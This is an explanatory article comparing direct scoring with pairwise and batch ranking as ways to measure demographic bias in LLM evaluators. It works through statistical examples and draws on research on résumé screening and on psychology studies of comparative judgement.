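# Direct scoring versus pairwise or batch ranking as tests for bias in LLM evaluators

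## Two ways to test an AI evaluator for bias

People now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge as well as to write. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes models that review contracts against company guidelines and screen job applicants against stated requirements. AI developers also use models instead of human raters to grade other models' answers, a practice that *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls "LLM-as-a-judge". A model in any of these roles is an LLM evaluator. It receives candidates or texts and returns a score, a choice or a ranking.

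An AI evaluator may treat some groups of people better than others for no good reason. Researchers test for this by having it score each candidate alone or compare two or more candidates side by side. The two methods often give different results for the same model, and researchers disagree about what kind of bias each one brings out.

### Changing one thing at a time

A bias probe tests whether something irrelevant changes an evaluator's judgement. The researcher takes a document and alters only the group cue, which is anything in the text that signals the candidate's group, such as a name, label, language or hobby. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If judgements shift systematically with the cue, the cue must be causing the shift, because nothing else differs.

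The design comes from experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four per advertisement. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names and half distinctively African-American names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, only the name can explain the gap.

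*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen LLMs in the role of employer, using 24,024 paired postings per model. The models gave a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, so a finding about an LLM evaluator means little without the model's name and a date.

A single pair of unequal scores does not prove that an evaluator is biased against a group. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues reported a test in which they made 80 named versions of each résumé and found no significant link between scores and the surnames of India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes. But one of their four models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same IT résumé 78 out of 100 under the name Pooja Duraisamy and 55 under Pooja Nadar, whose surname is from the protected group. Another model,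 Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave a legal résumé 78 with the protected-group surname and 55 with the other. Such differences can be large for an individual applicant and still cancel out across a group.

The names must also fall evenly across strong and weak applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report getting this wrong in a side-test of reworded prompts. Their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 at baseline, compared with 3.39 for the applications given White names. Under one rewording, the raw ratings averaged 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names, which looked like a penalty for Black names. The apparent penalty almost disappeared when they compared the groups on the same applications.

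### One résumé in three kinds of prompt

A researcher might invent an applicant for a job as a payroll clerk, with six years in a payroll office, a bookkeeping certificate and a four-month gap in employment. The researcher then makes two copies of the résumé and puts the name Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. Both names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

In **direct scoring**, also called pointwise scoring, the prompt contains instructions, one résumé, and usually a job description. The instructions can be a page of criteria or almost nothing. Vohra and Ravikiran used three sentences that ask for a priority from 1 to 5 and no explanation. The evaluator scores Emily's copy and Lakisha's copy in separate requests, so the two never appear in the same prompt. It might give Emily's copy a 4 and Lakisha's a 4 or a 3.

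After some hundreds of résumés and many names, suppose the White names average 3.90 and the Black names 3.82. The score gap is 0.08 points. That figure depends on the scale, since 0.08 is a small step between 1 and 5 and an invisible one between 0 and 100. To compare studies, researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

*standardised gap* (Cohen's *d*) = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

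With a standard deviation of 0.8, the invented gap is 0.10 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller gap in a real test in September 2026. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored job applications 0.047 points higher under Black names than under White ones. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the standardised gap was 0.04, too small to be statistically significant after correction for the number of groups, domains and formats they tested.

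In a **pairwise comparison**, the prompt holds both résumés and the evaluator picks the better one. In the payroll clerk example, Emily's and Lakisha's copies are word for word the same, so the right answer is a tie, and the result depends on whether the evaluator may give that answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats a résumé screener as a function that takes two candidates and returns one of them or an abstention. Many working systems don't allow abstentions, because they need a definite order to select the top few candidates. The comparison is then a forced choice, and an unbiased evaluator should select each group about half the time.

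The measure of bias here is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a group's candidates win. If Emily's copy and others like it win 220 of 400 comparisons, their win rate is 55 percent, five points above an even split. The order in which candidates appear can distort this rate. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings tended to favour the first candidate on the list, while those that Roy and colleagues tested tended to favour the last. The usual remedy for this position bias, which Wang and colleagues use, is to run every pair twice, once in each order.

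The measured bias depends heavily on how ties are counted. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of human employers, the same decisions can produce three different figures. Counted by applicant, the gap in callbacks was 3.2 percentage points. Counted by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups alike, mostly by calling nobody. Of the 157 advertisements where treatment differed, 111 favoured the White applicants, a win rate of 71 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, the rate drops to 52 percent.

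**Batch ranking**, or listwise ranking, puts three or more résumés in one prompt and asks for them to be ranked. Vohra and Ravikiran showed four applications at a time and asked for four ranks, allowing ties. An answer of 3, 1, 4, 2 puts the first application third and the second one first. Most of the batches that tested for bias without revealing the test contained applications of differing quality. In these batches, the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The counterfactual comparison is therefore between batches, with Emily's name on the payroll résumé in one and on a stronger or weaker résumé in the next.

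The mean rank is a group's average place. Because 1 is the best place, a lower mean rank is better, whereas a lower score is worse. In a batch of *n* candidates without ties, the average place is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2, so parity is 2.5 in a batch of four and 3 in a batch of five. One group can rise only if another falls. If an evaluator marked down every résumé with any group cue, direct scoring would show this when each résumé was compared with a copy without the cue, but a ranking in which every candidate carried a cue would not.

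Each method has practical advantages. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study of freelancers on the platform Malt, scored profiles one at a time in its main test, then had Gemini Flash 2.0 rank random groups of three because recruiters often weigh candidates against each other. But according to *RLPO* (2026), which deals with the ranking of reviews, the work of direct scoring grows in proportion to the number of documents, while the number of pairwise comparisons grows much faster. Scoring a hundred applicants one at a time takes 100 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if each pair is shown in both orders.

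A mixed procedure is easy to mistake for comparison. The evaluator scores each candidate alone, and ordinary software then sorts the candidates by score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, write it in two lines, where *r* is a résumé, *q* the criteria for the job and *f* the evaluator:

*s*ᵢ = *f*(*r*ᵢ, *q*)

*D*(*i*, *j*) = sign(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

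The decision *D* is +1 if candidate *i* scored higher, −1 if candidate *j* did, and 0 if they tied. Each prompt contains only one candidate, so position bias between candidates cannot arise and the evaluator cannot respond to a contrast between groups. When Chen and Xiao varied wording and layout without any group cue, Llama-3.1-8B changed 29.6 percent of its pair decisions. Those changes came entirely from changes in separate scores, so a ranking built this way is evidence about direct scoring.

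Direct scoring also produces many ties. When Wang and colleagues used each model's most likely score on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17 percent of pairs from a standard test set, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35 percent, although people had marked one answer in each pair as better. A recruiter who needs exactly ten names for interview would need another rule to separate candidates with the same score.

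### Three meanings of "implicit" and "explicit"

Much of the argument over the two methods is about which one finds "implicit" bias and which one finds "explicit" bias. Researchers use these words in several senses, three of which matter here.

The cue can be implicit, such as a name or hobby that hints at a group, or explicit, such as the line "a female wrote this". The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) lists leaving sensitive words out of the prompt as one of the usual ways to test for implicit bias.

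"Explicit" and "implicit" can also describe where the evidence comes from. Lin and Li write that an LLM may reject the premise of the question "Are men better at leadership?" and still prefer male candidates when it fills a leadership post. The answer is explicit evidence of an attitude, while the preference is implicit because the researcher has to infer it from decisions. Psychologists make roughly this distinction in people, and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to LLMs.

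A prompt can show or hide the contrast between groups. Direct scoring hides it, since each prompt holds one candidate. A ranking prompt can show it by repeating one application under four names, one per race, or disguise it by mixing in applications of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their five models what such requests were for. In open answers, the models described 89 percent of the plain batches as tests of fairness or bias, against 2 percent of the disguised batches and none of the single applications. The models' answers therefore depended on how visible the contrast was, but race may have little to do with it, since batches of applications identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood also reached 89 percent.

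Papers label these tests inconsistently because the same test can be explicit in one sense and implicit in another. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which used both methods to test résumé evaluation, calls ranking a test of "explicit bias" and says that direct scoring makes it easier to spot "hidden biases". Bai and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that relative decisions are the way to reveal implicit bias. *MALIBU Benchmark* (Mirza, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which had evaluators judge near-identical answers under different group labels, calls its paired comparison "a more explicit measure of implicit bias", a phrase that makes sense only if the two adjectives refer to different things.

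| Test | Group cue | Attitude | Contrast between groups | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, direct scoring | Hinted at, by names or activities | Inferred from scores | Hidden | "hidden biases" |
| Wen and colleagues, ranking | Named, as race labels | Inferred from ranks | Visible | Explicit |
| Bai and colleagues, relative decisions | Named or hinted at, depending on the task | Inferred from choices | Visible | Implicit |
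| Mirza and colleagues, single answers | Named | Inferred from scores | Hidden | Implicit |
| Mirza and colleagues, paired answers | Named | Inferred from scores and choices | Visible | "more explicit measure of implicit bias" |

The three comparative tests have nearly the same design under different names. Every test in the table, including direct scoring, infers the attitude from decisions, so all of them look for implicit bias in the psychologists' sense. The only necessary difference between scoring one candidate and comparing several is that a comparison can include different groups in the same prompt. Wen and colleagues also changed the cue. In their ranking prompt, they tell the model that each résumé has a different race label and ask it to return the races in order. A difference between their two sets of results could come from either change.

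*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms differently. It reserves "implicit" for preferences about style, such as length and tone, and "explicit" for the influence of outside cues, such as gender or a cited authority. On that definition, swapping names tests for explicit bias under any method.

The discussion below replaces "implicit" and "explicit" with plainer words where possible. It describes whether a cue names a group or hints at it, whether a researcher asks for an attitude or infers it, and whether a prompt shows the contrast between groups or hides it. When a researcher's argument depends on either label, the discussion keeps the word and defines it there.

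## One small preference measured by scores and by ranks

The same fixed preference can look negligible in one test and overwhelming in another. The worked example in this section uses a hypothetical evaluator, and its results are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

Suppose that an evaluator forms an inner rating of each résumé, on a scale from 1 to 5, by adding three things:

*rating* = *q* + *b* + *ε*

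Here *q* is the quality of the résumé. The bonus *b* is 0.05 points if the résumé has a White name and zero otherwise. The last term, *ε*, is random noise that varies from rating to rating, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, the two payroll clerks, have identical résumés, so *q* is the same for both and only Emily gets the bonus.

Real evaluators are noisy too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated each response ten times, and at least 20 percent of ratings differed from the most common one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on one benchmark Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Much of this noise depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traced between 38 and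 100 percent of the variance between repeated scores to its temperature setting of 0.7. At temperature 0, one judge gave identical scores every time.

The example therefore uses two noise levels, σ = 0.3 for a noisy evaluator and σ = 0.02 for one that is almost deterministic. The larger figure is plausible but probably high. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of good answers 50 times each, and the scores for the two sets of answers had standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The smaller is equivalent to about 0.27 on a five-point scale, and both include real differences between the answers to different questions as well as noise.

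### From a bonus to a win rate and a mean rank

In a forced choice, Emily wins when her rating is higher than Lakisha's. Subtracting one rating from the other removes *q* and leaves the bonus plus the difference between two random errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so this difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. That gives:

*win rate* = Φ(*b* ÷ (σ√2))

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent, and Φ(2) is about 98 percent.

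The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the same relation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) for people comparing weights, handwriting or children's drawings. His simplest version, Case V, works backwards from the share of comparisons one specimen wins against another to the distance between them. It converts the share into standard deviations and multiplies by the square root of two to get the distance in units of σ. Like the example, it assumes equal noise for both specimens, independent errors and a forced choice in every comparison.

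With σ = 0.3, Emily's win rate is about 54.7 percent, so a résumé without the bonus ranks above hers 45.3 percent of the time. Her rank in a batch is 1 plus the number of résumés ranked above hers. If hers is the only White name in a batch of five otherwise identical résumés, her mean rank is 1 + 4 × 0.453, or about 2.81, compared with 3 if there were no preference. If two of the five résumés have the bonus, each has an even chance of ranking below the other, and their mean rank is 2.86.

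Researchers can use the same steps to convert a standardised gap, which here is *b* ÷ σ, into the other two measures. For one favoured candidate in a batch of *n*:

*win rate* = Φ(*standardised gap* ÷ √2)

*mean rank* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × (1 − *win rate*)

If the candidates also differ in quality, the standard deviation of the ratings has to include those differences. The table below gives the results for identical résumés and for résumés whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. The bonus is 0.05 in every row.

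| Noise | Résumés | Standardised gap | Win rate | Mean rank in a batch of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | Identical | 0.17 | 54.7% | 2.81 |
| σ = 0.02 | Identical | 2.5 | 96.1% | 1.15 |
| σ = 0.3 | Differing in quality | 0.09 | 52.4% | 2.90 |
| σ = 0.02 | Differing in quality | 0.10 | 52.8% | 2.89 |

The almost deterministic evaluator picks the White name nearly every time when the résumés are identical, because nothing else separates the candidates. When résumés differ in quality, quality decides most comparisons and the bonus for White names changes only the close ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised batches mixed applications of differing quality, so their rankings would show less bias than rankings of identical copies even if the evaluator treated names the same way in both. By the same conversion, the standardised gap of 0.04 in their scores corresponds to a win rate of only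 about 51 percent.

Direct scoring can make the 96 percent preference almost invisible. If the evaluator reports whole numbers, Emily and Lakisha get different scores only when a rounding boundary, such as 3.5, falls between their inner ratings. With σ = 0.02, those ratings are usually about 0.05 apart, so about 95 percent of pairs would tie if the résumés were spread evenly along the scale.

### Why a high win rate can come from a small bias

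A win rate alone does not measure how large a difference in quality a bias can outweigh. Lakisha would draw level with Emily if her résumé were 0.05 points better, an eightieth of the distance from 1 to 5, whether Emily wins 54.7 percent of comparisons or 96 percent. An evaluator with a bonus of 0.2 and noise of 1.2 would also give Emily a 54.7 percent win rate, but Lakisha would need an advantage four times as large to draw level.

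Thurstone gave a similar example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). Of three specimens, the second beats the first in 71 percent of comparisons and the third beats the second equally often, yet one of the two gaps in quality is 50 percent larger than the other. The win rates are equal because the noise differs between specimens, which offsets the difference in the gaps.

In a bias probe, a researcher who lowers the evaluator's temperature may therefore reduce σ and raise the win rate, although the bonus has not changed. Average scores may be steadier. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. To measure a bias in units of quality, a researcher could improve Lakisha's résumé in small steps until she won half the comparisons.

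### How many tests each method needs

Comparison is not automatically more sensitive. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the bonus (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. Using identical résumés, they would need roughly these numbers of pairs:

| Noise | Unrounded scores | Whole-number scores | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 565 | 1,080 | 890 |
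| σ = 0.02 | 5 | 150 | 9 |

Unrounded scores need fewer pairs at both noise levels because a forced choice discards the size of the difference. A win by 0.8 points counts the same as a win by 0.01. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, a review of medical statistics, reports that reducing a continuous measure to two categories is equivalent to losing about a third of the data, which is close to the loss here. Whole-number scores also discard information, and they perform worst in both rows.

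The advantage of scoring depends partly on whether researchers count prompts or résumés. Scoring 565 pairs takes 1,130 prompts with one résumé each, while forced choice takes only 890 prompts but puts two résumés in each, for a total of 1,780. If the candidates being compared differ in quality, the bonus is harder to detect and researchers need about 3,360 choices. Direct scoring avoids this problem when every résumé is scored under both names, because the résumé's quality cancels out of the difference between its two scores.

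These figures assume that the evaluator is equally noisy under both methods. If comparison reduced the noise by about a fifth, forced choices in this example would detect the preference as well as unrounded scores do from the same number of pairs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies how accurately each method estimates the quality of a set of items. There too, whether comparing beats scoring depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgements.

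In real tests, sometimes scores and sometimes comparisons have shown a preference more clearly. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six AI judges of recorded speech and usually found clearer preferences in comparisons. But when they added half a second of silence to each end of a recording, Gemini-2.5-pro raised its score by a statistically significant 0.59 points out of ten, yet it preferred the longer version in only 51.2 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half.

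### Three reasons why a ranking may show more

Coarse scores can hide a preference that the evaluator already has. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied in 59.8 percent of pairs, and the direct comparisons tied in 3.9 percent. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked that answer 78.5 percent of the time, so GPT-5 could tell many of the tied answers apart. However, when Landesberg had models choose the best of four answers and counted the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

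Where scores fall on the scale also matters. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparison agreed better with human scores of research papers than separate scoring did, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted each method to its own base rate. This suggests that separate scoring had ordered the papers about as well as comparison had.

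Seeing candidates together may also **reduce noise**. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood may overrate two handwriting specimens at once. This shared error cancels when the judge compares them, but it may not cancel when the judge scores them separately, because the mood may change in between. His full law includes a correlation *r* between the two errors, which changes σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 0.8 and σ is still 0.3, Emily's win rate rises from 54.7 to about 60 percent, and the researchers need about 180 forced choices instead of 890.

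The best evidence for this comes from experiments with people. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 people each. Some participants estimated numbers, and others said which of two items had the larger number. When the researchers converted estimates of the distances between cities into comparisons, 46 percent were wrong, compared with 17 percent of direct comparisons. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though for rating advertising taglines the error rate was only slightly lower, at 29 percent compared with 31.

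The evidence for LLMs is harder to interpret. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which proposes a method of training language models, estimates that comparison had 4.5 times less noise than scoring. But the scores in that test used only about 3 percent of the effective range and had almost no relation to expert judgements, so the ratio probably reflects compressed scores as well as noise. In Yagubyan's results, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten, yet on average only 13.3 percent of its repeated choices went against its majority verdict. With independent noise of 0.3 points, about a third would have done so. Comparison may have reduced the noise or introduced something absent from separate scoring, such as position bias.

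**A changed judgement** is the only one of these explanations in which the two methods measure different things. The evaluator might give Emily's résumé no bonus when reading it alone, and give it one only when Lakisha's is beside it. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare items by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. If LLMs do not either, the invented evaluator is the wrong model for them, because it always works from separate inner ratings.

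Thurstone described contrast, a related effect in people in which an unusually good specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He suspected that contrast would be strongest when the specimens had no other differences to distract the judge. Two résumés that differ only in a name fit that description. But he also thought that contrast was slight when the specimens were close in quality, and these two are equal in quality.

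More data can distinguish a changed judgement from the other two explanations, coarse scores and noisy scores. If a bonus is present but the scores are too coarse or noisy to show it, finer scales, more résumés and repeated scoring should eventually reveal it. If the evaluator gives the bonus only when it compares résumés, separate scores will never show it. Repeated scoring alone may not be enough, because an almost deterministic evaluator can return the same rounded score every time.

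Without such a follow-up, even a large disagreement between the methods is ambiguous. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to both ends of each recording, UniSRM, a specialised speech judge, gave 86 percent of the recordings the same score as before. In direct comparisons, it preferred the padded version only 6.9 percent of the time, counting ties as half. An evaluator with very little noise would produce that result if it had a slight bias against silence that whole-number scores hid. A bias that arises only when UniSRM receives the two versions together would also produce it.

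## The argument from psychology that comparison exposes hidden bias

Researchers who test LLMs have cited studies of people to argue that comparison is the better way to find bias. Psychology experiments do not all support this idea. In a well-known hiring experiment, people who saw a man and a woman side by side relied less on gender than people who saw only one of them.

### Why people judge differently side by side

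Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The difference between the separate prices was not statistically significant, but the change in preference between the two conditions was.

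Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see one with 20,000, while a torn cover looks bad without any comparison. Evaluability is how easily someone can judge a value without comparing it to another. According to the hypothesis, when one option is better on a hard-to-judge attribute and the other is better on an easy-to-judge one, the hard attribute carries more weight when people compare the options than when they judge each alone, and the easy one carries less.

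Hsee found the same pattern with job candidates when he asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students could judge the grades easily but had little idea how much experience 10 or 70 programs represented. Those who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. Those who saw both tended to offer more to the one with more experience, though the difference was not statistically significant.

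### A hiring experiment in which comparison reduced bias

If gender is easy to notice and ability is hard to judge, comparing candidates should make evaluators rely less on gender and more on ability. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, working paper 2012, published in *Management Science* in 2016) tested this with American college students. Some played employees and did two rounds of a task, either adding two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 students played employers. They saw an employee's gender and first-round score, along with filler details such as nationality, and earned $1 for every correct answer their chosen employee gave in the second round.

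Some employers saw one person and chose either that person or a random draw from the pool of employees. Others saw a man and a woman and chose one of them or the random draw. In every pair, one person had scored 10, the pool average, and the other had scored 9. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not.

In the arithmetic task, 65 percent of employers who saw only the weaker man chose him, while 44 percent of those who saw only the stronger woman chose her. Of those who saw both, 57 percent chose the woman and 3 percent chose the man. Across both tasks, about 51 percent of employers chose the weaker performer when they saw one person, compared with about 8 percent when they saw two. Some of that drop would be expected by chance, because employers choosing at random would pick a given person half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, but 8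 percent is far below a third.

Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Comparison may move people from quick, intuitive judgement to more careful reasoning, or the second candidate's score may give them evidence against the stereotype. Evaluability is one version of the first explanation, but it fits this experiment less well than the dictionary one, because every employer knew that the average score was 10. Even those who saw only one candidate had something to compare the score with.

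In a smaller control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues showed employers one person's second-round score, which determined the payment, so employers no longer had to predict it. Employers then chose people from the stereotypically favoured group 46 percent of the time and people from the other group 43 percent of the time. This suggests that employers in the main experiment used gender as a clue to ability, though a poor one, and did not generally dislike hiring women for arithmetic or men for word puzzles.

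### The opposite claim about language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues argue in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025; preprint 2024) that comparing two candidates reveals implicit bias better than assessing each one independently. They use "implicit" in the psychologists' sense, for bias that researchers infer rather than ask about. In support, they cite two works on people: a 1980 review by Crosby, Bromley and Saxe of unobtrusive studies of racial discrimination, and *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants.

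The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. In a race version, people press one key for Black faces and unpleasant words and another for White faces and pleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairings switched. If someone is faster with the first arrangement, researchers infer a stronger association between Black people and unpleasantness. Kurdi and colleagues studied how well IAT scores predict behaviour towards other groups. After controlling for answers to direct questions about attitudes, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the IAT score was associated with an increase of 0.14 standard deviations in the behaviour. The correlations varied widely between studies.

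In the preprint, Bai and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from this research, that implicit biases are particularly useful for predicting how people behave in relative decisions. This means that an IAT score better predicts who will favour one group when the behaviour involves a choice between groups. It does not mean that people discriminate more when they compare candidates, and Bohnet and colleagues found that they discriminated less.

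The better prediction may also come from the similarity between the two measurements. The standard IAT compares two groups, so it resembles a choice between groups more than a judgement of one person. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* cites Kurdi and colleagues for the point that the test's predictive power depends on how closely it corresponds to the behaviour. A relative test also doesn't always predict better. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, the standard IAT had an average correlation of 0.079 with 250 outcomes, while the average was 0.098 for a version that measures associations with a single group.

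### The Word Association Test and the Relative Decision Test

Bai and colleagues built two tests for LLMs. The Word Association Test adapts the IAT by replacing reaction times with choices. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half about home and half about work, for example, and asks the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is:

*bias* = (home words as a share of Julia's words) + (work words as a share of Ben's words) − 1

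If Julia gets all the home words and Ben gets all the work words, the score is 1. An even mixture gives 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

In the Relative Decision Test, the model makes a decision about two people. In the hiring version, the researchers give it two names, such as Lakisha Jones and Kristen Baker, and ask it to write a short profile of each, write an advertisement for two jobs, such as secretary and executive, and recommend who should apply for which. An answer that recommends the Black candidate for the secretary's job and the White candidate for the executive's counts as 1, and the reverse counts as 0. An average of 0.5 over many runs indicates no bias. Other versions of the prompt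 describe the candidates' accents instead of naming them.

The main experiments ran from March to May 2024 and tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Each test showed bias on 19 of the stereotypes. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names in the association test, and Buddhism and body weight in the decision test. The models tended to favour gay people, so the bias did not always run against the disadvantaged group. The count also depended on the wording of the instructions. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues report consistent association bias for 15, 17 and 15 stereotypes under three sets of instructions.

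GPT-4 had done much better on existing benchmarks in December 2023. One consists of questions that the prompt does not give enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 percent of the time. Another benchmark contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person. When the prompt stated the person's race, GPT-4 answered yes 90.8 percent of the time for Black people and 89.2 percent for White people. When the prompt only implied race, the figures were 88.5 and 88.9 percent.

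### What GPT-4 did with one candidate at a time

Bai and colleagues also tested their central claim directly, though only on GPT-4. They changed the decision task so that the model wrote one profile and answered yes or no to one proposal, such as whether Ben should lead a workshop on home life. They found less bias than in the relative version of the task and concluded that "relative, not absolute, decisions reveal more biases."

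The results in the supplement by Bai and colleagues are more mixed. The table below shows how often GPT-4 agreed to give someone the less favourable role, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Less favourable role | Stereotyped group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-status job | Black: 1.00 | White: 0.96 |
| Drawing a negative word | Black: 0.62 | White: 0.13 |
| Workshop on a negative topic | Disabled: 1.00 | Not disabled: 0.00 |
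| Workshop on a negative topic | Older: 1.00 | Younger: 0.13 |
| Film with a negative theme | Fat: 1.00 | Thin: 0.25 |

For jobs, the bias almost disappeared, but GPT-4 approved nearly everyone for both the lower-status and the higher-status job, so there was little sign that it was judging the candidates. A yes-or-no answer can hide a preference, just as a coarse score can. GPT-4 might have rated the White candidate more suitable for the executive job if the prompt had asked for a number.

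Comparison revealed more bias on average, but not for every stereotype. In the disability test, when asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 always agreed that the disabled volunteer should lead the workshop on a negative topic and never agreed that the other volunteer should, which is the most extreme result possible. In two versions of the relative test, it gave that workshop to the disabled volunteer in 58 and 40 percent of cases, neither reliably different from an even split.

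The one-candidate version also did not completely separate the candidates. Its prompt began with the word association task, which named both Ben and Julia in the gender example, and then asked for one profile and one decision. The prompt therefore still contained the contrast between groups, and GPT-4 had just sorted words between the two names. The experiment would have been cleaner without the word association task.

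### Forced contrasts and associations without discrimination

One objection to the Relative Decision Test is that it creates an artificial contrast. The model must assign two people to two roles, one each, so it cannot recommend both for the executive job or reply that their names are irrelevant. It can avoid choosing only by refusing the task, which happened in about 20 percent of the decision tests.

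An unbiased model would assign the roles at random, or according to something other than group, so its average would stay near 0.5. A consistent departure from 0.5 therefore shows that the group cue matters, but like any win rate, it does not measure how strong the preference is.

GPT-4 showed almost no bias on the question about unemployed people, which also put a Black and a White person in the same prompt but let it answer that it did not have enough information. This suggests that the forced choice is important. Blaming someone for losing a job is also more obviously prejudicial than suggesting a workshop. Bai and colleagues chose less sensitive decisions on purpose, so their results cannot separate the effect of comparison from the effects of milder wording and a forced choice.

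Assigning roles is also different from picking the better candidate. Sending Julia to a wedding workshop and Ben to a management workshop follows a stereotype, but it doesn't rank one above the other. The executive and secretary example is closer to hiring because one job has higher status.

The other main objection is that an association is not discrimination. In her blog post about the preprint, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica argues that social associations are unsurprising in a system trained on huge amounts of human text. Some are accurate or useful, such as the knowledge that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. She adds that the measured size of a bias depends on which prompts researchers choose, and suggests giving more attention to tasks people are likely to use LLMs for, such as ranking résumés.

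Research on people partly supports this objection. A correlation of 0.079 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in an outcome. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) quotes earlier critics who concluded that the test could not predict individual behavior.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that debate and warn against equating their test with the human one. They reply that associations did predict decisions in GPT-4, with the odds of a discriminatory decision rising by a factor of about 2.7 for each one-point increase in the association score. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, with the associations first. Having written "Julia" beside "wedding", it may have been more likely to send Julia to the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues also designed the two tasks to match, which they note may make the result less relevant to ordinary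 use.

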